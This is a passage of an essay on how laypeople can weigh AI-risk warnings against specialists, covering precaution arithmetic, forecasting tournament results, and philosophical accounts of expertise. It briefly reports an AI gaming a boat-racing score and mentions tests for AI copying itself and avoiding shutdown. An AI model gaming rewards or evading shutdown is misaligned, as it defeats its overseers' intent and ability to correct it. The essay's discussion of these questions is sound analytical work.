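Expected cost shows how far apart the thresholds can be. Imagine that an amateur engineer warns that a dam has a hidden fault. If the warning is true and nobody acts, the dam will collapse and do £1,000 million of damage. Reinforcing it costs £20 million and would halve the chance of collapse. A survey costing £2 million would reveal for certain whether the fault exists. The expected costs, in millions of pounds, are:

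| Chance the warning is true | Do nothing | Reinforce at once | Survey first, reinforce only if needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 100 | 70 | 54 |
| 3% | 30 | 35 | 17.6 |
| 0.3% | 3 | 21.5 | 3.6 |

At 10%, the town should reinforce the dam if there is no time for a survey, although the engineer is probably wrong. At 3% reinforcement is no longer worth the money but the survey is, and at 0.3% the town should ignore the warning. The exact thresholds here are 0.4% for investigating and 4% for acting without a survey, while believing the engineer, in the sense of thinking the warning more likely true than false, takes more than 50%. In general a precaution pays for itself when

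chance the claim is true × share of the harm prevented × size of the harm > cost of the precaution.

This doesn't justify acting on every frightening claim. The 10% has to come from evidence, and "you can't prove it's impossible" is not evidence for 10%. Most alarming claims warrant a far lower probability, and merely describing a bigger disaster should not make up for a tiny one. The precaution also has to work. If reinforcement prevented only 1% of collapses, it would be a waste of money even with a 10% chance of collapse. Precautions can also be dangerous. Delaying a technology can delay cures or give a reckless competitor an advantage, and those harms belong in the same calculation with their own probabilities. No survey can settle the question of AI risk at a known cost, so in practice investigation reduces the uncertainty without removing it.

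The two kinds of AI dissenter therefore face different burdens of proof. Someone who warns of catastrophe can make a case for precautions without persuading anyone that catastrophe is likely. But someone who thinks the danger is overstated must show that catastrophe is not just unlikely but too unlikely to justify precautions, or that the proposed precautions would fail or cost too much. Arguments about cost and effectiveness often require little knowledge of machine learning, and an economist or a former regulator may be better placed to make them than an AI researcher.

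## Whether specialists have shown they can foresee AI

Deferring to specialists makes sense only if they are better than other people at the task in question. Muehlhauser complained in 2014 that nobody in AI risk had a record of predicting what AI does to the world. Since then, many people have published predictions with dates, and enough of those dates have passed to show who did well.

### When to trust an expert's judgement

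Daniel Kahneman was known for showing how badly people judge, while Gary Klein had studied firefighters and nurses whose snap judgements were often excellent. In *Conditions for Intuitive Expertise* (2009), they agreed that an expert's intuition deserves trust under two conditions. The environment must contain stable clues to what will happen next, and the expert must have had a long time to learn those clues, with prompt and clear feedback on mistakes. Chess masters meet both conditions, but people who pick stocks or predict politics years ahead do not. An expert's confidence is a poor guide to whether their intuition is sound, because people without skill can feel just as sure. Kahneman and Klein also warned that professionals are often skilled at some parts of their work but not others, and may not know which parts those are.

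Over about two decades, the psychologist Philip Tetlock collected tens of thousands of forecasts from 284 experts on politics and economics. On average, the experts did little better than chance and, as *When Will AI Exceed Human Performance?* (2017) notes, worse than crude statistical extrapolation. Those who explained everything with one big idea did worse than those who drew on many. In Tetlock's later tournaments, some people, known as superforecasters, did forecast well, but mostly on questions that resolved within a year or two.

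Building AI models meets Kahneman and Klein's conditions fairly well. A researcher changes the training method, runs it, and sees within hours or weeks whether the model improved. Forecasting AI capabilities is harder, but not hopeless. *When Will AI Exceed Human Performance?* argues that individual breakthroughs are unpredictable, but that longer-term progress in fields such as computer hardware and solar energy has been impressively regular. Forecasters can also check many of their predictions within a few years.

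Forecasting an AI catastrophe meets neither condition. Forecasters have no past cases from which to learn the warning signs, and if they wrongly predicted that AI would not cause extinction, nobody would survive to learn from the mistake. Smaller incidents provide some feedback, but people disagree about what they imply for larger ones. An AI pioneer's skill at building models is therefore little reason to trust their estimate of extinction risk, whether it is 50% or zero.

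### The Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament

The largest rigorous attempt to forecast catastrophe ran from June to October 2022, when the Forecasting Research Institute brought together 89 superforecasters and 80 experts. About 30 of the experts specialised in AI, and the rest in other dangers such as nuclear war and pandemics. Participants worked alone and then in teams, wrote out their reasons, and could win money for accuracy and for persuading others.

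Nobody can wait until 2100 to pay out prizes. For questions beyond 2030, the institute instead rewarded people for correctly predicting what the other experts and superforecasters would say, a method called reciprocal scoring. It encourages careful thought about other people's reasons, but there is little evidence that it identifies people who are right about the distant future. Hadshar, who wrote up the AI results with the institute, gives these median forecasts:

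| Outcome | Superforecasters | AI experts |
|---|---|---|
| AI kills more than 10% of people within five years, by 2030 | 0.01% | 0.35% |
| The same, by 2100 | 2.13% | 12% |
| AI leaves fewer than 5,000 people alive, by 2030 | 0.0001% | 0.02% |
| The same, by 2100 | 0.38% | 3% |

The experts thought extinction from AI by 2100 was about eight times as likely as the superforecasters did. But when the institute asked how they would spend an extra $10,000 on reducing existential risks, both groups gave AI the largest share.

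Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues (2025) report in *Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk* that after four months of debate, neither group had materially changed the other's views, though the organisers had hoped to bring them together. They suggest that people look for evidence that confirms their views when there is little risk that events will embarrass them. Consistent with this, the strongest believers in AI risk made extreme long-range forecasts but not extreme short-range ones, and they overestimated how worried other people were.

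The format may also have been at fault. In the comments under the Forecasting Research Institute's *Announcing “Forecasting Existential Risks”*, participants complain of slow discussion threads and anonymous teammates. One waited more than a week for feedback and by then had forgotten the question. The dropout rate was 51% among the experts and 19% among the superforecasters.

The experts were not a random sample of their professions either. About 42% had attended an effective altruism meetup, compared with 9% of the superforecasters, and concern about AI is common in that movement. People who gave high estimates of the risk from AI also tended to give high estimates for pandemics and nuclear war, so part of the disagreement may be about how fragile the world is.

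Estimates of tiny probabilities can also depend heavily on the format of the question. When the institute surveyed the public, asking for odds such as "1 in 10,000" instead of percentages lowered estimates of extinction risk by six orders of magnitude. An employee of the institute expected a smaller effect on experts and superforecasters, but the tournament did not test that.

In 2023 the Forecasting Research Institute tried again with 22 people and reported the outcome in *Results from an adversarial collaboration on AI risk*. Eleven were sceptics, nine of them superforecasters, and eleven were experts worried about AI. They read, argued and held video calls over eight weeks, and the median sceptic put in 80 hours. The sceptics' median estimate of an existential catastrophe by 2100 went from 0.10% to 0.12%, and the worried group's from 25% to 20%. Of the six worried participants who lowered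 their estimates, three attributed the change to new attention to AI risk from policymakers and the public. Each side could summarise the other's arguments well, so misunderstanding explains little of the gap.

### Who was right about the next few years?

Some of the tournament's 172 questions had early deadlines, and 38 have now resolved. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* gives the probability each group assigned to four AI outcomes that came true. Three are scores on the standard tests MATH (competition mathematics), MMLU (exam questions in many subjects) and QuALITY (questions about long texts). The fourth is AI reaching the gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad, which happened in July 2025.

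| Outcome | Superforecasters | Experts |
|---|---|---|
| MATH score | 9.3% | 21.4% |
| MMLU score | 7.2% | 25% |
| QuALITY score | 20.1% | 43.5% |
| Olympiad gold by 2025 | 2.3% | 8.6% |

Both groups underestimated AI progress, the superforecasters by more. The experts gave each of the four outcomes between 2.2 and 3.7 times the probability that the superforecasters gave it. Multiplying these likelihood ratios would favour the experts' view of AI progress by about 65 to 1, but the outcomes are far from independent, since general improvement in language models contributed to all of them. The true ratio is probably much closer to that of a single question.

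Across all 38 questions, the experts and the superforecasters were about equally accurate, and both were too optimistic about green technology. The experts' median forecast for carbon dioxide captured directly from the air in 2024 was 0.60 million tonnes and the superforecasters' was 0.32 million, but the actual figure was 0.01 million. Individuals in both groups also failed to beat a simple rule that extrapolated existing trends. The experts' advantage on the AI questions may therefore have come from knowing the field or just from expecting faster technological progress in general.

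Jacob Steinhardt, a machine learning researcher, had found a similar pattern in forecasts of AI test scores from 2021 to 2023. According to *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026), AI experts and superforecasters both underestimated progress. By the second year the machine learning researchers' forecasts had improved, while the superforecasters' were still too low. Quick feedback evidently helped the researchers, as Kahneman and Klein would predict.

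Experts have continued to underestimate AI progress. In late 2025, the median expert on the Forecasting Research Institute's standing panel expected the best AI to solve 14% of the problems on a hard programming test in 2026, and 33% by the end of 2030. A model reached 33% soon after the survey closed, according to the institute's *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research*. That is only five problems out of 15, so the score is noisy, but the panel also underestimated progress on longer tasks. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, measures the length of the software tasks that a model can finish with 80% success, based on how long they take humans. In spring 2026, the median expert forecast 3 hours 24 minutes by the end of the year, but before the survey closed a model had already reached 3 hours 6 minutes.

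The superforecasters seem to have learned from such results. By that spring, they expected AI to manage eight-hour tasks in 2028, two years earlier than the experts did, according to the Forecasting Research Institute. Superforecasters have generally expected slower AI progress than experts, but that may no longer be true.

The institute also asked its panel for the chance that AI would solve, or substantially help to solve, a Millennium Prize Problem, one of seven problems that each carry a $1 million prize. LEAP's *Wave 2* (2025) reports a median expert forecast of 10% by 2027, 20% by 2030 and 60% by 2040. One specialist wrote that current AI did not seem capable of this sort of creative mathematics. In November 2026, Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released a proof of one of the seven, the Riemann hypothesis, found with the company's AI. The Lean and Mathlib communities certified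 the proof as correct in *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (November 2026).

Some of the low forecasts reflected the question's rules rather than doubts about AI. The question counts a problem as solved only when the Clay Mathematics Institute accepts the solution, which takes at least two years from publication. In Reynolds's interview *A Professional Superforecaster Walks Us Through His AI Progress Forecasts*, Dan Mayland gave only 2% for 2027 because of this rule, but 40% for 2030. A forecaster who gave a low figure for 2027 will probably score well even if they believed that AI could never do the mathematics, so comparisons of forecasters' records should take into account what the question required.

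Todd (2026), in *AI wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, reaches much the same ranking for the 18 months to October 2026. Superforecasters and the public underestimated progress most, and AI experts underestimated it less. Company leaders were mostly a little too optimistic, and the advances they predicted within six months tended to take six to 18. Todd had argued in 2025 that AGI by 2030 was a serious possibility, so this conclusion suits him, but he also judges his own forecasts too slow. On the speed of progress, at least, insiders have forecast better than their financial interests would lead one to expect.

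### How people worried about AI have scored

At the end of 2024, AI Digest invited people to forecast AI progress over the following year. Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks trends in AI, helped analyse the answers. The 421 forecasters fairly represented the views of the AI-safety community, though not those of its most senior people. Half expected machines to outperform human workers at every task by 2030, and three quarters thought there was more than a 10% chance that this would lead to something extremely bad, such as human extinction.

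The forecasters' median predictions for technical tests were good. They predicted 40% on FrontierMath, a set of very hard mathematics problems, and the result was 40.7%. On SWE-bench Verified, a set of real programming problems, they predicted 88% and the best model scored 80.9%. Their worst miss was on a cybersecurity test, where they predicted 62% and AI reached 82%.

They did less well on AI's effects in the world. They expected the combined annualised revenue of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI to reach $16 billion, but it reached $30.4 billion. They were wrong partly because the survey used an outdated starting figure. They gave only a 30% chance that OpenAI would raise its rating of its models' chemical and biological risk to "high", which it did. But they overestimated public concern, expecting 2% of Americans to name computers or technology as the country's most important problem, when only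 about 0.6% did. So people who worry about AI don't exaggerate everything about it, since in this survey they underestimated both a danger and a commercial success.

The most detailed set of predictions from the community is AI 2027, a scenario published in April 2025. It describes AI systems taking over AI research and reaching superintelligence by the end of 2027. In early 2026, AI Futures Project's *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* (2026) compared the scenario with events and reported that progress on measurable quantities was roughly 65% as fast as predicted. Most of the qualitative predictions, such as coding agents that behave more like employees than assistants, were on schedule. The forecasters chose the measures and graded their own predictions, though the main result was unfavourable to them.

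Their forecast dates have since become earlier again. *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026) cites METR's estimate that progress at Anthropic has roughly doubled in speed, and its guess that AI accounts for perhaps 80% of the increase. If that is right, AI's contribution to AI research is five months ahead of the AI 2027 scenario. The AI 2027 forecasters now all expect automated researchers to surpass the best human ones in 2027, whereas in August the most bullish of them gave only a 50% chance of that before 2029. The measurement behind this forecast is still uncertain, as METR would not be surprised by any figure from 1.3 to 3 times the historical rate. FutureSearch, a company whose forecasters studied the AI 2027 models in 2025 and concluded that progress would be slower, says many of the scenario's predictions now look remarkably close to reality.

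*Situational Awareness*, the 2024 essay in which Aschenbrenner predicted AGI by 2027, had a mixed record after two years. Its forecasts of growth in computing power were roughly right. Its projection of $520 billion of AI infrastructure investment in 2026 was, if anything, too low; Matthews (2026), in *The AI people have been right a lot*, puts the likely total at $650 billion to $700 billion. But AI revenue was behind the essay's projection in spring 2026. Aschenbrenner also expected open models, which anyone can download, to fade, yet the best of them were only a few months behind the leading American systems. This matters because much of the essay's political advice assumed that guarding technical secrets would give the United States a lasting lead. The deadline for the AGI prediction has not yet passed.

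In 2015, Vox journalist Dylan Matthews went to an effective altruism conference and wrote that a technology that did not exist was distracting a movement capable of helping the world's poorest people. He now thinks he was obviously wrong. He had been doubtful partly because mainstream computer scientists, banks and insurers were not preparing for a shock from AI. He has concluded that such institutions are worse at predicting the future than he thought, or less interested in trying. He had also distrusted anything that sounded like futurism, but now thinks abstract reasoning about AI worked "shockingly well in this case".

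Matthews now trusts the people who took AI seriously in 2015 much more than he did then, partly because some of them have since made accurate short-term forecasts. He doesn't claim that they were right about the danger, which they disagreed about then and still do. He also acknowledges that the Extropians, an earlier group of technological optimists, made many bad predictions. This matters because a community looks more farsighted when one picks it out after it has been right about something big. Matthews also has an interest in the community's reputation, since he now works for the philanthropic organisation formerly called Open Philanthropy, a major funder of AI safety. Still, he took the opposite view in his 2015 article.

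### From capabilities to catastrophe

A reader commenting on the forum copy of *The AI people have been right a lot* had once thought AI was a "nothingburger" but now agreed that the safety community had been right about AI's progress. The reader added that whether the community was right about the risk was a different debate. Much of the case for deferring to AI-risk specialists depends on how far being right about progress is evidence of being right about risk.

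The records bear somewhat on danger because the same habits of thought shape forecasts of AI progress and of its dangers. In the 2023 project, the sceptics tended to assume that the world usually changes slowly, and they distrusted theoretical arguments with many steps. Both habits are sensible in most fields, but slow change was a bad assumption about AI, and theoretical arguments about it did better than Matthews and many others expected. Someone who thinks catastrophe is unlikely because of these habits should therefore be less confident. Faster progress also leaves less time to develop safeguards, which almost everyone would agree raises the danger.

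But speed explains only a small part of the disagreement. For AI to cause a catastrophe, someone must first build sufficiently powerful AI, and that AI must then cause the harm. Forecasts of test scores are mainly relevant to the first step. In the 2023 project, both groups gave about a 90% chance that AI would surpass people at nearly all economically relevant thinking by 2100. They disagreed about what would follow. The worried group's median date for AI displacing humans as the main force shaping the future was 2045, and the sceptics' was 2450.

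In a survey after the 2022 tournament, superforecasters put the chance of extinction from AI by 2100 at 0.225% and experts put it at 2%, about nine times as high. When the institute asked them to assume that AGI arrives by 2070, the superforecasters' figure rose to 1% and the experts' to 6%, still six times as high. The comparison is rough, because the two questions were worded slightly differently and only 23 experts answered the second, but it suggests that superforecasters would remain far below experts even if they accepted that AGI will arrive by 2070.

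The Forecasting Research Institute also tested whether the tournament's more accurate participants were more worried. It found correlations close to zero between accuracy on the resolved questions and estimates of long-term risk. This is weaker evidence than it sounds, because the 38 questions ranged from hydrogen prices to bioweapons, and accuracy on them may not show much about who understands AI. But in the AI Digest survey, which covered only AI, people who expected human-level machines by 2030 were also no more accurate about 2025 than those who expected them later. Since a year of forecasts didn't distinguish these two groups, it is unlikely to show who is right about extinction.

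The most accurate forecasters also disagree with one another. A commenter on the tournament announcement pointed out that Samotsvety, a group with an excellent forecasting record, gave higher estimates of AI risk than the average superforecaster. This is only one group, and the commenter shared its concern, but the example is enough to show that not all good forecasters think the risk is tiny.

More time may not help much either. Participants in the 2023 project looked for questions that would be answered by 2030 and bring the two sides closer together. One of the best was whether METR or a similar group would find that AI had developed dangerous abilities such as copying itself and avoiding shutdown. A typical pair of opponents started 22.7 percentage points apart and expected the answer to close the gap by 1.2 points, or about 5%. That is an average over both possible answers, and a clear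 demonstration of dangerous behaviour could move people more. In the institute's illustration of a highly informative question, a sceptic's estimate of the risk rises from 1% to 3.4% if the answer is yes and falls to 0.4% if it is no.

Catastrophe also depends on how governments, companies and the public respond, and the community's record of predicting those responses is weaker. The AI Digest forecasters' predictions of public concern were off by a factor of three after one year. An unexpected regulation or a successful safety technique could prevent deaths even if AI became as capable as forecast.

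On how fast AI will advance, specialists have earned more trust than superforecasters had in 2022, and much more than the general public. Their views on catastrophe deserve serious consideration, and the lowest estimates should rise somewhat. A reader who starts from the superforecasters' 0.38% and now thinks AGI by 2070 is likely should move to around 1% on the superforecasters' own reasoning, and somewhat higher if their assumption of slow change looks discredited. No forecasting record justifies going as high as 20%, which would require arguments about whether AI systems would pursue dangerous goals and whether people could stop them.

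### Disagreement as a sign of an immature field

Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, who wrote *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025), think the disagreement among AI experts suggests that the field is immature, since experts in a mature technical field don't normally disagree this much about what a machine will do. In *But experts don’t all agree about the risks!*, a page that accompanies the book, they note that three scientists shared a Turing Award, computing's highest honour, for the research behind modern AI. Two of them, Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, warn about superintelligence, and the third, LeCun, dismisses the danger.

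Yudkowsky and Soares argue that a field's immaturity would usually be reassuring. Physicists who were still arguing about the basic properties of matter could not have built an atomic bomb. But AI companies can make their systems more powerful without understanding how they work, because they "grow" the systems' abilities through training instead of designing them. Yudkowsky and Soares compare this to physicists producing larger and larger explosions while disagreeing about the basic principles of their field.

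This is a good answer to anyone who treats the disagreement as a reason to relax, but it gives weaker support to the book's own conclusion. Yudkowsky and Soares partly admit this when they write that disagreement alone does not establish their thesis. If the science of AI is at the stage of alchemy, nobody is in a good position to be nearly certain about superintelligence, including people who are nearly certain it would kill everyone. Yudkowsky and Soares can reply that people who don't understand a powerful machine are more likely to make it go wrong than right. That may well be true, but it is a claim about engineering that needs its own evidence. Experts can also disagree for reasons unrelated to the field's immaturity, such as different ideas of what counts as a serious risk.

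In the 2021 essay series *The Most Important Century*, Karnofsky argued that there was no expert consensus for or against his claims about transformative AI, because no established field was devoted to the question. Climate science, by contrast, has large research institutions and decades of observations to test its models against.

More people work on AI forecasting now than in 2021, so there is a record on capabilities to examine, but there is still no comparable record on catastrophe. "The experts disagree with you" is therefore a weak reply to an outsider who disputes the danger, though it would be a stronger one to someone who disputes a well-tested theory in physics. An outsider who says that progress is about to stall has a harder case to make, because most forecasters who expected slow progress in recent years were wrong.

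## How a layperson can compare a dissenter with specialists

Forecasting records can't settle who is right about the danger of AI, so a reader has to compare dissenters and specialists in other ways. *Experts* (Goldman 2001) gives the standard philosophical account of the problem, in which two people who claim expertise contradict each other and a novice must decide which to believe without becoming an expert. A scientist can judge a colleague by comparing the colleague's claims with their own view of the subject, but a novice doesn't know the subject well enough to do this.

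Goldman defines an expert as someone who knows far more truths about a subject than most people do and can use them to answer new questions. People can have a reputation for expertise without meeting this definition, and a novice mostly sees reputations. Goldman considers five kinds of evidence that might help a novice judge experts: the experts' arguments, the number of other experts who agree, other experts' appraisals of their competence, their interests, and their track records.

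### Watching a debate you can't referee

An expert's argument can contain "exoteric" statements, which anyone can check, and "esoteric" ones, which a novice can't tell are true or false. A novice could directly accept the conclusion of an argument that depended only on exoteric statements, but most expert arguments include esoteric ones. A novice also usually can't judge how strongly the evidence supports the conclusion.

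Novices can test some claims about AI for themselves, which is harder to do in most technical subjects. Someone who hears that chatbots can't solve a certain kind of puzzle can type one in and see. Claims about what a superintelligence would want are much harder to check, even for specialists.

Goldman thinks a novice can still learn something indirectly from how a debate goes. Suppose one expert answers all the evidence the other offers, but the other never responds in turn. The novice can't tell whether the answers are correct, but the pattern suggests that the first expert knows more. Quick, smooth replies may suggest the same, though Goldman trusts them less because skilled debaters and well-coached witnesses can give them too. Written exchanges are therefore better evidence than live debates, since both sides have time to look things up.

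### When another expert adds nothing

Counting how many people hold each view can mislead a layperson, even if it seems safer than judging a debate. Goldman gives the example of a guru whose followers believe whatever the guru believes. A thousand such followers add no evidence beyond the guru's own opinion, even though each is exactly as reliable as the guru.

Bayes' rule shows why. Suppose expert X believes a claim, and then you learn that expert Y believes it too. Y's agreement multiplies your odds by

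P(Y believes it, given that X does and it is true) / P(Y believes it, given that X does and it is false).

If Y is as likely to agree with X when X is wrong as when X is right, this ratio is 1 and Y's agreement adds no evidence. This is true even if Y copies X only 40% of the time, as long as the rate doesn't depend on whether X is right. But if Y checks X's reasoning and ends up agreeing 90% of the time when X is right and 60% when X is wrong, the ratio is 1.5, and Y's agreement is some evidence that X is right.

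Jennifer Lackey, another philosopher, doubts that real experts are ever as dependent as the guru's followers. In Worsnip's summary of her objection in *Deference to Experts*, experts check some of one another's work and choose which views to pass on, so each additional expert adds at least a little evidence. Goldman largely accepts this about scientists who criticise each other. But he rejects John Pollock's suggestion that novices should treat experts' opinions as independent until they learn otherwise, because people in the same field so often take their views from the same third person.

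Lackey is probably right that the extra evidence is seldom zero, but it can be very small, as in the earlier calculation where a hundred experts counted as about three. When experts are divided, the smaller group can outweigh the larger if its members are more reliable and reached their views more independently. Readers of an open letter about AI can check whether a signatory has published their own reasons or has ever disagreed with the letter's organisers about anything important. Signatories who have done neither shouldn't add much evidence.

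### Degrees, funding and eclipses

Other experts also appraise people by awarding degrees, jobs and prizes, which a novice can check in minutes. But Goldman points out that these credentials are another form of agreement. Established experts give them to people who have mastered the methods and beliefs that those experts consider fundamental, even if the methods are bad.

Interests are often easy to check too. Goldman cites a 1999 study of research on new cancer drugs, in which 38% of the studies funded by non-profit organisations reached unfavourable conclusions, compared with 5% of those funded by drug companies. Some of that gap could be innocent, if companies paid to study only their most promising drugs. A novice gets little help when both experts have something to gain, or when a whole field exaggerates its results to attract funding. (A later section looks at the money on each side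 of the AI debate.)

Goldman thinks track records may be the best evidence. Worsnip attributes to Elijah Millgram and Thi Nguyen the objection that checking a track record seems to require the knowledge that the novice lacks. Goldman answers that a statement only experts can judge now can become one that anyone can check later. Today only an astronomer can say whether there will be a solar eclipse over Santa Fe on a given day in 2130, but people there on that day will be able to see whether it happens. If someone repeatedly gets such questions right, and each had many possible answers, luck is a poor explanation. The novice can then also give some credit to people whom that expert trained or recommends.

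Checking track records works well for forecasts of AI test scores, which anyone can look up a year later, but not for forecasts of extinction. Goldman also acknowledges that novices often can't see a track record at all, like jurors who hear two expert witnesses and can't leave the courtroom to investigate them.

### Anderson's shortcut through consensus

The philosopher Elizabeth Anderson is more optimistic than Goldman. In *Democracy, Public Policy, and Lay Assessments of Scientific Testimony* (2011), she argues that citizens don't need to assess the science if they can identify what trustworthy scientists agree on. She applies her criteria to global warming and concludes that anyone with an ordinary education and web access can easily do this.

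Her criteria cover expertise, honesty, responsibility and consensus. For expertise, a layperson looks at whether someone has a relevant degree, does research in the field and has the respect of other researchers in it. Signs of dishonesty include conflicts of interest, past fraud and misrepresenting opponents. Irresponsible experts avoid peer review, or keep repeating a refuted claim without answering the refutation. Finally, the layperson checks whether the people who pass these tests agree.

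Worsnip objects that these criteria mostly measure status. They won't persuade someone who thinks scientific institutions reward people for affirming climate change, because that person already doubts whether status shows reliability. Deferring to experts is good advice if "expert" means someone with a proven record of being right, but it is hard to follow. It is easy to defer to people who merely have the title, though this is sometimes a mistake.

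A more basic problem for AI risk is that the last step produces no answer. Hinton and LeCun both pass any reasonable test of expertise in machine learning, and they disagree. Michael Huemer, a philosopher whom Worsnip discusses, thinks laypeople should suspend judgement when experts disagree, since it would be arrogant to expect to solve what the experts could not. *No Trespassing! Abandoning the Novice/Expert Problem* is also pessimistic about whether a novice can reliably get from doubt to a better justified judgement in such cases.

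Anderson's tests of honesty and responsibility are still useful because a reader can apply them to one person at a time. For example, a reader can check whether a campaigner who cites Field's survey reports both the share of experts who say researchers should be concerned about catastrophic risks and the share who say those risks are overstated.

### Who is trespassing?

Experts also mislead novices by passing judgement in fields where they lack competence. The philosopher Nathan Ballantyne called this "epistemic trespassing" in a 2019 paper of that name. Linus Pauling, who won the Nobel Prize in Chemistry, later promoted large doses of vitamin C as a treatment for colds and cancer, against the weight of medical evidence. The public had good reason to think him brilliant, which made his mistake more persuasive.

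In the debate about AI, specialists and outsiders alike make confident claims about subjects outside their own fields. Philosophers and psychologists make them about what machine learning can or can't achieve, and computer scientists make them about jobs, politics and history. Hinton, for example, knew a great deal about image recognition but much less about how hospitals work. In 2016, he said that hospitals should stop training radiologists because AI would outperform them at reading scans within five years. Software did become good at reading scans, but hospitals kept hiring radiologists.

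Milton Mueller, a professor of public policy who has studied information technology for four decades, told Georgia Tech in January 2026 that computer scientists "often aren't good judges" of technology's social and political implications. He thinks they focus on how AI works and are overwhelmed by its success. His article *Artificial General Intelligence* (2025) describes AGI as an illusion that distracts from governing digital technology. He would rather leave medical AI to medical regulators and the copying of training data to copyright law than write universal rules for AI.

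Regulation is Mueller's own subject. But he also argues that the laws of physics rule out an all-powerful AI, and that if a machine does something wrong, computer scientists can reprogram it. One of his examples is an AI that played a boat-racing game and learned to circle the course collecting points instead of finishing the race. He sees a flaw in the scoring, which programmers could correct. Many AI-risk specialists would agree about the flaw, and they use such cases to show how hard it is to specify what you want. Whether programmers could still notice and correct such a mistake in a far more capable system is a question about computer science, which is outside Mueller's field.

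Ballantyne points out that some questions can't be answered from within a single field. The danger of AI is one of them, so everyone who gives an overall answer goes outside their own field at some point, and it would make no sense to ignore them all. A reader can instead find the step on which a dissenter's argument most depends and ask whether the dissenter knows that subject, or has at least taken advice from people who do. For example, an economist who argues that AI will spread slowly because companies are slow to reorganise is relying on their own expertise, but not if the argument depends on language models being unable to reason.

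### Fluency without practice

The sociologists of science Harry Collins and Robert Evans distinguish "contributory expertise", the ability to do the work of a field, from "interactional expertise", the ability to talk about it as its practitioners do. In their account, an outsider can become qualified in the second sense, without a degree or a laboratory, by spending years in conversation with practitioners.

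Collins had spent decades studying physicists trying to detect gravitational waves, and he tested his own fluency. He and a gravitational-wave physicist answered the same technical questions, and nine researchers in the field tried to identify the physicist from the answers. Seven couldn't tell, and the other two picked Collins.

Goldman has a similar category, the expert in a weak sense, who knows a field's evidence and arguments without necessarily being right about its main questions. Reading alone can make someone a weak expert, but Collins and Evans don't think it can produce interactional expertise. Readers of published papers seldom learn which results specialists privately distrust, or which well-known argument they stopped taking seriously years ago. An outsider who has only read about AI may attack a position that no specialist still holds.

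A journalist or philosopher who has spent years talking to AI researchers could be well qualified to assess their claims. A layperson can check, for example, whether specialists who disagree with the outsider's conclusions still accept the outsider's descriptions of how the systems work. But these conversations can only teach an outsider what the researchers know, and they don't know much about the chance of catastrophe. The outsider may also pick up the researchers' blind spots.

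### Do dissenters overestimate what they know?

Psychologists have tested whether people who reject a scientific consensus know as much as they think. Nick Light and four colleagues published the best-known study in *Science Advances* in 2022. *Science opponents believe their knowledge ranks among the highest* (Dolan, 2022) describes its five parts. In the first two, the researchers randomly assigned each of 3,249 American adults one of seven issues: climate change, genetically modified food, nuclear power, vaccination, evolution, the Big Bang or homeopathy. Participants gave their opinion on the issue, rated their understanding of it from 1 to 7, and then answered 34 true-or-false questions about science in general, such as whether all insects have eight legs.

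The more strongly people opposed the consensus, the better they thought they understood the issue and the worse they tended to do on the test. In a third study, 1,173 people could bet on scoring above average, and opponents of the consensus tended to earn less. Two smaller studies in 2020, of 501 and 695 people, found similar patterns for COVID-19 vaccines and for policies to slow the disease. According to Portland State University's *Overconfidence bolsters anti-scientific views, new PSU study finds*, the pattern did not appear for climate change, evolution or the Big Bang, perhaps because opinions on such issues depend more on political or religious identity.

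This study's findings transfer poorly to people who disagree with AI experts. Light and colleagues chose issues on which scientists broadly agree, so they knew which end of the scale counted as opposition. Experts disagree about the danger of AI, so the researchers would have had to choose between Yampolskiy's end and LeCun's. Their participants were ordinary members of the public, and an average across thousands of them is little guide to one person who has studied a subject for years. The study also tested knowledge of general science, and a person can know how many legs an insect has without knowing how companies train AI systems, or the reverse.

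In *People with more extreme attitudes towards science have self-confidence in their understanding*, Fonseca, Pettitt and colleagues (2023) linked high self-rated understanding to strong attitudes both for and against science. Certainty is therefore poor evidence of knowledge, whether it comes from a dissenter or a specialist. The study is most useful to readers who are about to trust their own reading of the arguments. Before overruling anyone, they could test their understanding by explaining to someone else how a language model learns.

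### Cegłowski and the people in funny robes

A reader who understands an argument may still do better to distrust it. Maciej Cegłowski, a programmer and essayist, defended this idea in a talk at a web developers' conference in Zagreb in October 2016. The text, Idle Words' *Superintelligence* (2016), is still one of the best-known attacks on fears of superintelligence, and it is now old enough to compare with what has happened since.

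Cegłowski asks his audience to imagine meeting people in funny robes who say that a UFO is coming in two years, and finding their case airtight after an hour's conversation. Someone who considers only the arguments, the "inside view", should join them, but someone who takes the "outside view" notices that they live in a remote compound and speak in unison, and concludes that they are a cult. Cegłowski thinks the arguments for AI risk are weak, but says that even people who find them convincing should hesitate, because the movement resembles a religion, with an apocalypse, a promise of immortality and requests for money.

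The reasoning behind this is sound. Cegłowski borrows it from the blogger Scott Alexander, who as a young man read one crackpot history after another and believed each in turn. Since the histories contradicted one another, Alexander concluded that he was too easy to persuade. If false arguments convince you as often as true ones, being convinced has a likelihood ratio of 1 and shouldn't change your mind.

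But the rule applies equally to Cegłowski, who is funny and persuasive and argues largely by analogy. For example, he says that Stephen Hawking couldn't talk a cat into a carrier, so a brilliant AI might not be able to manipulate us. A listener who is too easily persuaded to judge Nick Bostrom's book on superintelligence has the same problem with Cegłowski's analogies.

Outward signs can also change while the arguments stay the same. In 2016, Cegłowski acknowledged that Hawking found the case for worry persuasive. By 2023, many of the best-known AI scientists had signed the statement on extinction, and few of them looked like cult members. Someone who relied only on the outside view should have become more worried over those years, even without hearing a new argument.

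The talk also begins with a case in which the inside view worked. Before the first atomic test, physicists at Los Alamos asked whether the explosion might set fire to the atmosphere. The question sounded like a crank's, but they did the calculation and found a satisfactory margin of safety. Cegłowski says they could be confident because they understood nuclear reactions fairly well, whereas our understanding of the mind is at the stage of alchemy. If so, nobody can rule out a disaster from AI with an equivalent calculation.

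His technical claims have had mixed success. He said that AI was advancing because developers poured huge amounts of data into relatively simple neural networks, which describes the following decade quite well. He inferred that an AI could not repeatedly improve such systems except by retraining them on more data. But AI now does a good deal of the work of AI research, and METR guesses that it accounts for most of the recent acceleration at Anthropic. AI is thus helping to build better AI, though not by rewriting itself over a weekend like the program in his parody. He also suggested that an AI might need decades of something like childhood, but developers now train new models in months.

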